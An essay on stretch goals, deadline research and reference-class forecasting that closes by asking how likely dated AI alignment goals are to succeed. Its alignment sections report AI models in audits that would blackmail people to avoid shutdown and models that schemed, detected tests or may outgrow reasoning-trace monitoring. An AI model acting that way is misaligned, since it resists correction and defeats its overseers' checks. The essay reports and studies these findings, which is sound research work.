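A stretch goal is a target deliberately set beyond what current methods are likely to reach. Advocates hope it will lead people to abandon small improvements and look for a completely different approach. They usually cite famous successes, often Apollo, but people remember those cases because they succeeded.

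*Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (Gary, Yang and colleagues, 2017) avoided that problem by assigning goals at random. Participants played an airline simulation three times, each covering ten years, and the researchers compared total profits in the third run. The moderate goal was the profit that half the players in a pilot test reached when doing their best, and the stretch goal was the profit that only the top tenth reached. In the first experiment, managers on an executive MBA course worked in teams of two or three, with goals of $60 million and $315 million. In the second, 59 students worked alone.

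| Participants and goal | Median profit | Average profit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, moderate goal | $120 million | $112 million | $113 million |
| Managers, stretch goal | $6 million | $144 million | $219 million |
| Students, moderate goal | $138 million | $149 million | $115 million |
| Students, stretch goal | $185 million | $362 million | $527 million |

(The paper gives the median and average for the managers' moderate goal the other way round, but the ratio of average to standard deviation that it also reports fits only the order shown here.)

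Stretch goals made results vary much more. A few airlines did extremely well, while many made little money or went bankrupt. Only 19% of the managers' teams and 13% of the students reached or nearly reached the stretch goal. About 10% of the pilot players had reached that level without a target, so the goal raised the success rate only slightly, if at all.

Gary and colleagues conclude that stretch goals did not improve typical or average performance. This is reasonable for the median but less secure for the average, which was more than twice as high among students with a stretch goal. The difference was not significant in a test that reduced the influence of the best performers, but an experiment with 59 people could easily miss a real gain. The average matters more than the median to a funder who backs 50 teams and needs only one to succeed, while a funder with a single team has more reason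 to worry about the median.

Many students stopped pursuing the stretch goal. Before the first run, students with stretch and moderate goals were about equally committed to them, at 5.4 and 5.8 on a ten-point scale. By the third run, commitment had fallen to 4.0 for stretch goals and risen to 6.1 for moderate ones. Students with a stretch goal were by then aiming an estimated 47% below it, compared with 18% below for those with a moderate goal. An official date may therefore be a poor guide to the date a team is working towards.

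Sitkin, See and colleagues (2011) argue in *The paradox of stretch goals* that these goals appeal most to the organisations least able to withstand a failure, because a struggling company is looking for a dramatic recovery. An organisation with spare money and recent successes can better withstand a failed attempt at a new approach. Their argument is theoretical, but three of them later reported in *The Stretch Goal Paradox* (Sitkin, Miller and See, 2017) that stretch goals rarely work out in practice, giving Yahoo as an example. If they are right, the people who announce the boldest dates will tend to be poorly placed to meet them, and will miss them more often than the difficulty of the work alone would suggest.

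### The dispute over harmful goals

*Goals Gone Wild*, a 2009 paper by Ordóñez, Schweitzer and two other business school researchers, argued that managers set far too many goals. It said that specific, hard goals can narrow people's attention, encourage risky and unethical behaviour, inhibit learning, damage an organisation's culture and reduce people's interest in the work itself. One of its examples was the Ford Pinto. Ford's management wanted a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000, and the designers achieved this partly by putting the fuel tank where a rear-end collision could make it explode.

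According to CBS News, Locke and Latham replied that the critics relied too heavily on anecdotes and had abandoned good scholarship. They had a point about the anecdotes, since the Pinto's designers were also under pressure from competitors, and examples of disasters do not show how often goals cause them. Locke and Latham had themselves warned about several of the pitfalls, including setting outcome goals for people who still need to learn. *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), the critics' rejoinder, called for more research into the full range of goals' effects.

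Experiments do support some of the claimed harms. When Barry Staw and Richard Boettger asked students to correct a paragraph, those given a specific goal of fixing the grammar were less likely to fix errors of content than those told to do their best. In a 2004 experiment by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Bambi Douma, students with a specific target in a word game were more likely to overstate their scores, especially when they had narrowly missed the target. In Gary and colleagues' experiment, students with a stretch goal were more willing to take risks. All the subjects were students doing short tasks, so we still don't know how common such behaviour is among scientists.

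Misreporting is the most serious of these harms for anyone estimating how often dates are met. Sponsors can meet a date without lying by changing what counts as success. The leprosy programme met its target partly because patients left the register sooner, and Helion stopped promising net electricity. More pressure to meet a date gives sponsors more reason to change the definition of success, so scorers should use the one published with the original date.

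### Time pressure and creative work

Teresa Amabile and colleagues studied time pressure in everyday work by collecting more than 9,000 daily diary entries from 177 employees at seven American companies. The employees belonged to 22 teams whose projects called for creativity, in industries such as chemicals and high technology. Each day they rated how much time pressure they felt and described something that had happened at work. The researchers looked for evidence of creative thinking in these descriptions.

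*Creativity Under the Gun* (Amabile, Hadley and Kramer, 2002) reported that people were 45% less likely to think creatively on the days with the most pressure than on other days. The effect carried over to the following day. Yet people tended to feel more creative under pressure, so a team may misjudge how well a deadline is working.

However, people could be creative under heavy pressure if they believed the work was urgent and could concentrate on one problem for much of the day. More often, high-pressure days were full of meetings and unrelated demands. Some of the harm attributed to deadlines may therefore come from interruptions, which managers can reduce without moving the date.

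The diary study was observational, and a project in trouble can cause both time pressure and a lack of new ideas. Other studies had different results. Markus Baer and Greg Oldham found in 2006 that creativity was highest under moderate time pressure, but only among employees who were open to new experiences and had colleagues and managers who supported creative work. Frank Andrews and George Farris, who followed scientists and engineers at a NASA laboratory for five years, reported in 1972 that those who felt more time pressure generally performed better afterwards, unless the pressure was well above what they wanted. Managers may have given their best people more to do. Still, this is one of the few studies of time pressure on scientists, and it does not support the view that pressure always hurts research.

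More recent evidence comes from structural biology, where scientists race to be the first to publish a protein's structure. In *Race to the Bottom*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein compared proteins by how important they seemed before anyone had worked out their structures. Scientists finished the more important ones faster but produced less accurate models of them. The drop in quality was much smaller among publicly funded groups that had less reason to race, which suggests that hurrying caused it. These scientists were under pressure from rivals rather than a deadline, but a deadline can also tempt researchers to publish before the work is ready.

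### Longer funding for scientists

*Incentives and Creativity*, by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011), is the best-known field study of time horizons in science. It looked at biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity. At the time, HHMI supported scientists for five years at a time, let them change direction, and was lenient at the first renewal. Those it dropped still got funding for about two more years. A standard NIH grant usually lasted three to five years, paid for a particular project, and was hard to renew without results.

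Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards, because HHMI chooses exceptional scientists and a comparison with average grant holders would be unfair. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their earlier record, and gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled HHMI's choices. Then they compared how the two groups' output changed after the appointments.

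The HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the most cited 1%. They also published more papers that did badly compared with their own earlier work, and moved into new topics more often. One would expect these results if scientists with more time and less fear of failure try riskier ideas.

The researchers could match scientists only on what they could observe, and HHMI's judges may have recognised promise that did not show in a publication record. HHMI also gave its scientists more money, prestige and freedom as well as more time, so we cannot tell from the study how much the longer horizon contributed. These scientists also did not have to deliver a particular result by a particular date. The study therefore suggests that patient funding leads to more discoveries, but not that it leads to any chosen discovery sooner.

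In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham tried to separate the effects of a grant's length from those of its size. They asked American professors how hypothetical grants of randomly chosen lengths and sizes would affect their research. Tenured professors said longer grants would make them more willing to take risks, but untenured professors, who could lose their jobs if a risky project failed, did not. Both longer and larger grants would make professors less concerned with speed. All these effects were small, and the professors would give up very little money for more time. They were predicting their own behaviour, which people often do badly, but their answers suggest that HHMI's longer terms alone do not explain its scientists' success.

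## Why engineering goals and discovery goals fare differently

In the goal-setting experiments, hard targets helped people who already knew how to do the work. The history of dated goals suggests a similar hypothesis, that programmes meet their dates more often when the principles are known and only design, building and testing remain. Apollo and the Human Genome Project fit this hypothesis, as does the missed date for conquering cancer. Malaria and fusion power fit less well, because planners in both fields knew much of the underlying science and still missed their dates.

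### Why the Moon was easier than the ghetto

Shortly before Apollo 11's launch, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy told NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, that the money would be better spent on feeding people. Paine answered that poverty made Apollo "look like child's play", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon*. In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could land people on the Moon could not solve the problems of its poorest city districts. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011), Nelson still saw little progress in how schools teach children.

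Money explains part of the difference. Drug companies, for example, neglect some tropical diseases because the patients are poor. But Nelson (2002) points out in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* that many needs go unmet even though a solution would earn a good profit. His explanation is that know-how advances fastest where people can try out a change, get a clear result and repeat it elsewhere. Aircraft designers could test a new shape in a wind tunnel before anyone flew it. But a teaching method that works in a laboratory school often fails in other schools, partly because researchers can't say exactly which parts of it mattered. Its lasting effects may also take years to appear.

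A reliable effect can be enough without a theory. Sailors prevented scurvy with citrus juice long before anyone discovered vitamins, because an instruction to drink juice is hard to get wrong. Lacking a theory can still do harm. The Royal Navy later switched from lemons to limes, which contain much less vitamin C, and scurvy broke out on its Arctic expedition of 1875.

### Three rules for technological fixes

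In December 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, published three rules in *Nature* for judging when technology can solve a social problem. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises their main examples, vaccination and teaching children to read.

The first rule is that the technology itself must do most of what is needed to solve the problem. A vaccine does nearly everything needed to prevent a disease, so it works even in what Sarewitz and Nelson call a "notoriously dysfunctional health care system". No method of teaching reading is as effective, because so much depends on the teacher, the class and the child's home.

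Second, people must be able to judge the results by criteria that few would dispute. Vaccines have always had opponents, but their benefits are clear enough for doctors, parents, schools and insurers to coordinate their use. By contrast, no method of teaching reading has become dominant for long, and after a century there is no compelling evidence that teaching has become more effective.

The third rule is that research helps most when it improves a standard technical core that already exists. The first vaccine came from folk knowledge and trial and error, and researchers have improved on it for more than 200 years. Pielke adds in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* that the Covid-19 vaccines came quickly partly because scientists had studied messenger RNA for decades.

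Sarewitz and Nelson think research programmes should not promise short- or medium-term success on problems that do not meet these conditions. This advice applies to deadlines, although the rules are not about them. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) describe the rules as a broad heuristic, and the rules leave a lot to judgement, such as how much of the cause and effect a technology has to contain. Few technologies will meet them as well as vaccines do, and Sarewitz later called vaccines "an exception, not an exemplar" in *The Vaccine Exception* (Issues in Science and Technology).

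### The seven cases compared

For each case, the table uses the earliest goal that had a date for the main result, so that later successes don't influence the choice. "Target adapted" means the sponsors relaxed the result they wanted while keeping to a date. Several entries are judgement calls.

| Goal | Principle known | "Done" measurable | Work divisible | Cheap to retry | Target adapted | Money assured | First date met |
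|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land on the Moon by end of 1969 | yes | yes | yes | partly | no | yes | yes |
| Sequence the human genome by 2005 | mostly | yes | yes | yes | yes | mostly | yes |
| Conquer cancer by 1976 | no | no | partly | no | no | yes | no |
| Eradicate malaria by about 1963 | mostly | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Build a demonstration fusion plant by 2000 | partly | yes | partly | no | no | no | no |
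| Make a significant advance in AI in summer 1956 | no | no | yes | partly | no | no | no |
| Prove a famous conjecture | no | yes | rarely | yes | no | little needed | no date set |

The table gives the hypothesis some support. Both goals that met their dates relied on principles that were at least mostly known, and neither of the dated goals without known principles succeeded. But the malaria and fusion goals failed even though their principles were known.

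### Cases that do not fit

Malaria planners knew how the disease spread and had an insecticide, DDT, that could stop it, so eradication counts as an engineering goal if "principle known" is read loosely. It fails Sarewitz and Nelson's stricter rule about cause and effect, because DDT's effectiveness depended so much on the local mosquitoes.

Polio is a harder case for the rules themselves, because its vaccine is the kind of technology Sarewitz and Nelson had in mind. The vaccine helped cut US cases from almost 58,000 in one year of the early 1950s to none in 2000. Yet worldwide eradication is long overdue, because it requires reaching nearly every child as well as having a vaccine. A technology can therefore meet the rules for one goal but not for a more ambitious one.

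The number of people who have to cooperate also matters. In *Technology policy and global warming*, Mowery, Nelson and Martin argue that Apollo and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, are poor models for climate policy because the government was both the developer and the only customer. Neither project needed millions of households to buy what it built. Polio campaigns, by contrast, need parents' consent, and much of the fall in American cancer deaths depended on people giving up smoking.

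Whether fusion power rests on a known principle depends on what counts as the principle. Physicists have understood since the 1930s that joining light nuclei releases energy, and the hydrogen bomb demonstrated it on a huge scale in 1952. But they did not know how to keep hot fuel confined for long enough in a machine that a power company could run. A forecaster therefore needs to ask what is known about every step the goal depends on.

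Mathematical conjectures are a different kind of exception. Discovery goals are expected to take a long time, but they are not always late. AI systems and the mathematicians working with them settled about a third of the most-discussed problems within six months of 2026. Nobody knows how much work is left until someone has the idea, so the result can come decades after a target date or well before it. Adding a few years to the date usually helps for a road or a dam, but it does not remove this uncertainty.

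### What separates the hits from the misses

Several pairs of features in the table perfectly separate the goals that met their dates from those that missed them. If partial answers count as yes, Apollo and the genome project are the only dated goals with both known principles and assured money, and the only ones with both known principles and cheap retries.

This is weak evidence, because seven hand-picked cases cannot prove a pattern. Six of them had dates, and only two met theirs. The table's six features can be paired in 15 ways. Even if coin flips decided every entry, there would be about a one in five chance that at least one pair appeared in both cases that met their dates and in none that missed. We therefore need other cases to choose between the explanations.

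A programme can miss its target date even when it has ample money and relies on known principles. The National Ignition Facility was well funded but reached ignition late. Artemis missed its 2024 date for landing people on the Moon, although engineers have known how to do this since 1969 and NASA has committed billions of dollars to new landers.

There is better evidence that projects meet their dates more often when retries are cheap and informative. In Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data, solar farms usually finished on time and nuclear plants hardly ever did, although engineers knew how to build both. A solar company installs thousands of identical units and can correct a mistake on the next one, whereas nuclear builders may wait years for another chance. The two kinds of plant also differ in many other ways, including safety rules.

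The search for an HIV vaccine is a more direct test. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but more than 40 years later none has been licensed. The field has had plenty of money and a standard technology to build on. Yaqub (2015), in *Variation in the dynamics and performance of industrial innovation*, attributes much of the difficulty to two obstacles to learning: testing in people is risky because the body cannot clear an infection that a faulty vaccine causes, and no animal is a good substitute. Yaqub finds that the same two factors explain much of why some of 33 other diseases have vaccines and others do not.

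Planners can apply this in advance by estimating how many informative trials will fit before the target date. NASA flew the Saturn V three times in the 14 months from November 1967, and the genome centres could check their output every week. A malaria team needed about three years for each full trial, which left time for only two in any one place between 1955 and 1963. If each trial has an independent 20% chance of working, two trials give a 36% chance of at least one success and ten give 89%.

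More trials help only if people learn from the failures or try something different. For most of the hard Erdős problems, all of GPT-6 Astra's repeated attempts failed, even though they were easy to repeat and the results were clear. Easy retries are therefore most valuable when the principles are known or the solver is improving.

### Whether anyone could have applied the labels in advance

Apollo may look like an engineering goal only because it worked. If NASA had never fixed the F-1 engine's unstable combustion, historians might now describe this as an unsolved scientific problem that Kennedy's advisers had overlooked. However, NASA's engineers had judged a landing feasible in 1961. *Reflections on the Moon*, a 1969 editorial in *Physics Today*, recalls that a reasonable bookmaker gave odds of a thousand to one against success when Kennedy set the goal. A British bookmaker did give one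 customer those odds, but that was a novelty bet in 1964, not an expert forecast.

Some experts, such as Spiegelman, also correctly classified curing cancer as a discovery goal five years before the target date. But Farber and Holland were much more hopeful, and Congress had no easy way to tell who was right.

The Manhattan Project is a useful test because its leaders recorded their judgements before they knew the outcome. In October 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, told President Franklin Roosevelt that British scientists thought a bomb could be ready in about two years. According to the Department of Energy's *Making of the Met Lab*, Bush warned that the case was not proved, and Roosevelt told him not to go beyond research and development yet.

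A month later, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) was more confident. It called an explosion from enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium needed for a bomb, "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". It expected an all-out effort to produce bombs within three or four years. But its estimate of the uranium-235 required for one bomb ranged from 2 to 100 kilograms, because nobody had enough of it to make the necessary measurements.

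According to Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the atomic bomb project still faced several questions at the start of 1942 that could have stopped it. Nobody knew whether a plant could separate enough uranium-235, or whether ordinary uranium could sustain a chain reaction and produce plutonium, the other possible explosive. A chain reaction needs a multiplication factor above 1, meaning that each generation of neutrons produces a larger one. Early tests with commercial uranium oxide gave a factor of 0.87. Purer material raised it to 0.98 by May and 1.007 in July, and on 2 December physicists in Chicago achieved a sustained reaction.

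Thirteen days later, Bush (1942) wrote in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* that the project had until recently been mainly research into scientific principles, and that it was now time to apply them. The report put the chance that uranium-235 would explode at 95% or better. It estimated that, if the project had the highest priority for materials and staff, regular bomb production had an extremely small chance of starting before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945, and a good chance by the middle of 1945. Roosevelt approved the production plans on 28 December, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

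The first test took place on 16 July 1945. Measured from December 1942, the slippage ratio was about 1.0 against the date Bush thought likely. The Academy's range of three to four years was also right, while the British estimate was too short by about half. Bush expected the project to cost about $400 million, but it cost about $2 billion, so the project met his date partly because the government kept paying.

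In this case, people correctly labelled the project as engineering two and a half years before the result, but they had not foreseen every problem. In 1944 physicists found that plutonium from the production reactors emitted so many stray neutrons that the planned plutonium bomb would have fizzled. They had to develop a much harder design, which compressed the plutonium with explosives. The uranium bomb could still use the simpler design, so the project had another way to produce a weapon if the new design failed. Bush's committee had kept several production methods going because it thought it unsafe to narrow them further.

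The Manhattan Project is a famous success, however, and people have also called goals engineering problems too early. Congress did so in its 1980 fusion Act, before any experiment had reached breakeven. Bush's committee had much better evidence, since a chain reaction was already running in Chicago. Requiring a demonstration of the essential effect before calling a goal an engineering one would be reasonable, but that test would have wrongly included malaria eradication, because DDT had already stopped transmission in several countries.

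## Which reference class fits deadlines for solving alignment

If a goal counts as engineering only once someone has demonstrated the essential effect, aligning superintelligence is still a discovery goal, because there is no superintelligence yet to demonstrate control of. AI companies have still set dates for it and for some of the work leading up to it. Researchers disagree about which past problems it resembles, and their comparisons range from boiler safety to P versus NP. A four-year goal looks anywhere from 4% to 95% likely to succeed, depending on the comparison.

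### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI announced its four-year goal for superintelligence alignment in July 2023 and promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, check that the system was aligned, and then run it on a vast scale to work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI acknowledged that existing methods would not be enough and that it needed scientific breakthroughs.

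OpenAI's four-year deadline for solving alignment does not seem to have been based on an estimate of the work. Jan Leike, who led the team with co-founder Ilya Sutskever, said at the time that the technology might develop very quickly and that he would rather solve alignment too soon than too late. By contrast, Kennedy's date for the Moon landing was NASA's own estimate plus two years.

The team lasted ten months, until Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI reassigned the remaining 25 or so people. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to the promised share, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of them said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or almost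 nothing until the last year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

Forecasters had little faith in the goal by then. The website Metaculus, which combines many people's predictions, has a question titled *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* (NMorrison, 2023), with a deadline of 30 June 2027. In September 2025 the 215 people who had answered it put the chance at 1%. A company could announce a solution that does not work or keep a real one quiet, but so low a forecast still suggests that they thought a solution by the deadline was unlikely.

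In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He reported real progress, and called GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI mainly checks its models by reading the reasoning they write out during a task, and Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything out. With seven months left, OpenAI will almost certainly miss the date.

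### Anthropic's dated goals

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. In the same essay he said he would bet strongly on it becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The second milestone is somewhat more demanding, but the two are close enough to suggest that he set 2027 as a stretch goal, several years ahead of his own forecast.

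In 2025 researchers had found perhaps only 3% of the features (patterns of activity that correspond to concepts) in one medium-sized model. Anthropic had identified more than 30 million, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion. By October 2026 interpretability was an important part of Anthropic's alignment assessments, but the company did not claim that it could reliably detect most problems. Such a claim would be hard to check because nobody knows how many problems remain undetected. It is also unclear whether "by 2027" means the end of 2026 or the end of 2027.

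Anthropic has a better record with smaller goals. In February 2026 it began publishing a list of dated safety goals, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* gives the outcomes:

| Goal | First date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report on rules for keeping customers' data | 1 April 2026 | finished on 29 March |
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | announced on 2 April |
| Inventory for an isolated research network | 15 May 2026 | moved to 30 September, then broadly met |
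| Prototype for proving which model wrote an output | 30 September 2026 | broadly met |
| Match outside hunters at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | met on 6 October 2026 |
| Systematic checks of Claude's alignment | 1 October 2026 | partly met, retired on 19 October |

Four of these six goals met their first dates, if we ignore the one-day gap in the second row. That is far better than most large projects do, but the goals had at most ten months to run, and most described work that Anthropic already knew how to do.

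The last two rows are the most useful for thinking about alignment. Anthropic could measure how well people and machines found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Its automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. The alignment goal had no comparable test. Anthropic kept its published principles for Claude up to date, as it had promised, but tested its arguments for Claude's alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped a routine review of training data because the review had found nothing that other checks had missed. It then retired the goal while it considered which goals would help alignment most.

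### From the steam engine to P versus NP

In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be. It runs from trivial, through the steam engine, Apollo and P versus NP, to impossible. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's alignment work, applies the scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). If developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, he thinks alignment is about as hard as the steam engine and they should be able to solve it. But he thinks it could well be as hard as Apollo. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he does not rule out something close.

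*How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2026, attempts to put numbers on the scale. Most of them are rough estimates that the essay's author got from AI models:

| Problem | Work so far, in person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000 to 30,000 | about 1700 to 1900 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | about 3.5 million | early 1900s to 1972 |
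| P versus NP | 3,000 to 6,000 | since 1971, unsolved |
| Alignment and AI safety | 3,600 to 27,000 | since 2001, unsolved |

Alignment is 10% to 20% done, by the essay's guess. If the work so far comes to about 10,000 person-years, near the middle of the range, then 40,000 to 90,000 remain. Finishing in four years would take 10,000 to 22,500 people working full time, compared with an average of 400 over the past 25 years.

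Olah's scale doesn't measure how long a problem takes to solve. Steam engines are near the easy end, yet making them reasonably safe took two centuries, while NASA landed on the Moon eight years after Kennedy's speech. P versus NP is near the hard end but has taken less work than steam boilers did. The biggest difference between Apollo and P versus NP is how much money can help. A government could hire hundreds of thousands of people to build a rocket, but very few people can work usefully on P versus NP, and nobody knows whether ten times as many would solve it sooner.

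### Many attempts or only one

Leike thinks of alignment as practical research that improves by trial and error. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he argued that alignment research is easier to judge than to produce, so people could check work done by AI systems. He now leads alignment research at Anthropic, and in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he describes how its models improved during 2025. An AI auditor puts each model in tempting situations, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and another AI judges the model's behaviour. The models released in September and November behaved much better than those released in May. Some earlier models would blackmail people to avoid a shutdown, and fairly simple additions to the training almost eliminated this kind of behaviour.

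Others expect safety to come from many imperfect measures together. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that no single brilliant idea will solve the problem, and that developers will need several layers of protection that cover one another's gaps. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he is quoted as reasoning that new models improve gradually and no single one will be able to take over, so developers can fail many times and learn from their failures.

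Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that we will get only one chance, because a failure with a system powerful enough to kill everyone would leave nobody to try again. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he does not claim that any of the difficulties would be impossible to overcome with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He worries that simple, robust solutions tend to come late. For decades, most neural networks used a complicated mathematical function that trained badly in networks with many layers. It took researchers that long to discover and adopt a far simpler function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone, and works much better.

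In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, compare alignment to space probes and nuclear reactors. Engineers cannot reach a probe to repair it after launch, and a reactor can go from stable to exploding faster than its operators can react. They also compare current AI research to alchemy, because it has working recipes but no theory to explain them.

The two camps disagree less about the present than this suggests. Leike writes that aligning superintelligence remains unsolved, and that researchers are still working on "easy mode" because people can read and understand what today's models produce. He thinks aligning superintelligence may be extremely difficult, but that people need only build a system that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they trust more than themselves. He expects that system to be able to do the rest.

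The choice of reference class depends largely on whether researchers can learn what they need to know about stronger systems from mistakes with weaker ones. Hubinger thinks they can learn something, but that the misbehaviour seen so far is the easy kind. Models that schemed have mostly written down their schemes where researchers could read them. He worries most about training AI to pursue goals in the world over long periods, such as running a company, because this rewards gathering resources and power. Developers had done little of this training when he wrote, so the evidence from 2025 could not settle whether he was right.

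### How alignment compares on the features that mattered before

The two camps are partly talking about different goals, so it makes sense to score them separately:

| Feature | Aligning today's models | Aligning superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Principle known | partly | no |
| "Done" measurable | partly | no |
| Work divisible | yes | partly |
| Cheap to retry | yes | disputed |
| Target stays the same | no | no |

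Pachocki says nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise to situations unlike their training, and that researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Developers might manage without a theory, as sailors did when they used citrus juice against scurvy. But developers can't test a method on superintelligence, so they have no way to know whether it will work there.

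Automated audits measure the alignment of today's models, though Leike calls these audits very imperfect. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour weaker evidence of alignment. Hubinger points out that there may be no reliable way to tell whether an answer from a system much more capable than people is good, because people would not understand the answer well enough.

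Alignment research divides fairly well into parts that separate teams can pursue at the same time. Hubinger lists nine directions, including interpretability and methods for overseeing smarter systems. Researchers can also practise on models they have deliberately made misaligned, where they know what they should find. This is somewhat like testing an aircraft in a wind tunnel. The two camps disagree about whether such practice counts as a chance to fail and try again, with little lost, at aligning superintelligence.

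Alignment is a moving target because each new generation of models can do things the last one could not. Malaria campaigns had a similar problem when mosquitoes became resistant to DDT. People can also change the target. OpenAI's 2023 plan included building a trustworthy automated researcher as a step towards aligning superintelligence. That step would be a major achievement, but anyone who announced in 2027 that it alone had met the original goal would be relaxing that goal.

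On these features, aligning superintelligence looks more like conquering cancer by 1976 than like Apollo. Its prospects are better in some ways, since researchers can run an experiment on a model in days rather than wait years for a clinical trial. Aligning today's models looks more like an engineering goal, though developers have to meet it again for every new model.

### What each comparison predicts for a four-year goal

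Suppose a company announces today that it will solve superintelligence alignment in four years, and that its own plan takes the full four years.

About 27% of the large construction projects in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data finished on time. The share is lower, but less certain, for projects that depend on new technology. Among the NASA programmes that started with the least mature technology, perhaps one in six finished roughly on schedule. If 30% of such projects never finish, the overall chance is 0.7 × 17%, or 12%. If delays instead follow a normal curve, as Dubos and colleagues assumed, the chance is about 8%, so 10% is a reasonable estimate.

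A famous conjecture has a 4% chance of being solved within four years at the old rate of 1% a year, and a 95% chance at the rate of late 2026. Bergal suggests that the time taken to settle conjectures may be informative about open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that these problems resemble mathematics.

The last method uses only how long alignment has gone unsolved, not what kind of problem it is. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularised this kind of reasoning in 1993. It assumes that the present is equally likely to fall at any point between the day people took up a problem and the day they solve it. If they have already worked on it for T years, they will solve it within t more years only if at least T/(T + t) of the total time has already passed. The chance of that is t/(T + t). *How hard a problem is alignment* counts 25 years of work, starting with a 2001 paper by Yudkowsky,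 so the chance of a solution in the next four years is 4/29, or about 14%.

| Comparison | Chance within four years | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Large construction projects | 27% | builders already knew how to do the work |
| New-technology projects | about 10% | small sample, mostly known principles |
| Famous conjectures, old rate | 4% | few people worked on each one |
| Famous conjectures, late 2026 | 95% | six months of data, from problems with checkable answers |
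| Years already unsolved | 14% | ignores everything else |

A simple average of the five is 30%, but that number means very little. Without the 2026 conjecture rate, the other four average 14%. Every ten percentage points of weight on the 2026 rate then add about eight points to the estimate:

| Weight on the 2026 conjecture rate | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| none | 14% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 20% | 30% |
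| 50% | 54% |

However a forecaster weights the other four comparisons, their average stays between 4% and 27%. So the forecast depends mainly on how closely they expect alignment research in the next four years to resemble mathematics in the second half of 2026.

These figures are for a new goal with four years left and a sponsor that keeps its promises. They do not apply to OpenAI's 2023 goal, which has seven months left and no longer has the team OpenAI created to pursue it.

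### Why there is no single correct class

Any single event belongs to many classes. The outcome in question may be common in some and rare in others, and nothing about the event itself determines which class is correct. OpenAI's goal was a four-year plan, a corporate announcement, a software project and an unsolved scientific problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argued that every major interpretation of probability faces some version of this problem, though people often treat it as a flaw in theories that define probability as a frequency. He responded by treating conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, a 27% chance given only that the goal is a large project does not contradict a 4% chance given only that it is a famous conjecture.

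That is a good way to understand the five estimates, but a decision-maker still needs one number. The forecaster must then weight the estimates using details of the problem, such as whether anyone can check a solution, which brings back the inside view. Someone who already expects success will probably find Apollo the more natural comparison, while a pessimist will prefer P versus NP.

In his 2021 essay *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people used the term "outside view" too broadly. They applied it not only to counting similar cases but also to extrapolating trends, making loose analogies, deferring to experts and distrusting any conclusion that sounded strange. The evidence for the outside view comes mostly from forecasters who counted cases, and it does not carry over to everything else that goes by the same name. Kokotajlo recommended dropping the term and saying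 which method one is using.

This criticism applies to much of the argument about alignment. Comparing alignment to Apollo is an analogy, and so is the claim that alignment will always be twenty years away because fusion was. Gott's rule doesn't use any past cases, and its result depends on the start date we choose. The chance is 6% if we count from 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines pursuing purposes we did not really want, and 29% if we count from 2016, when researchers at Google and elsewhere published a list of concrete safety problems. Only the figures for construction, NASA programmes and conjectures come from records of what happened, and none of those records includes an attempt to control something smarter than its makers.

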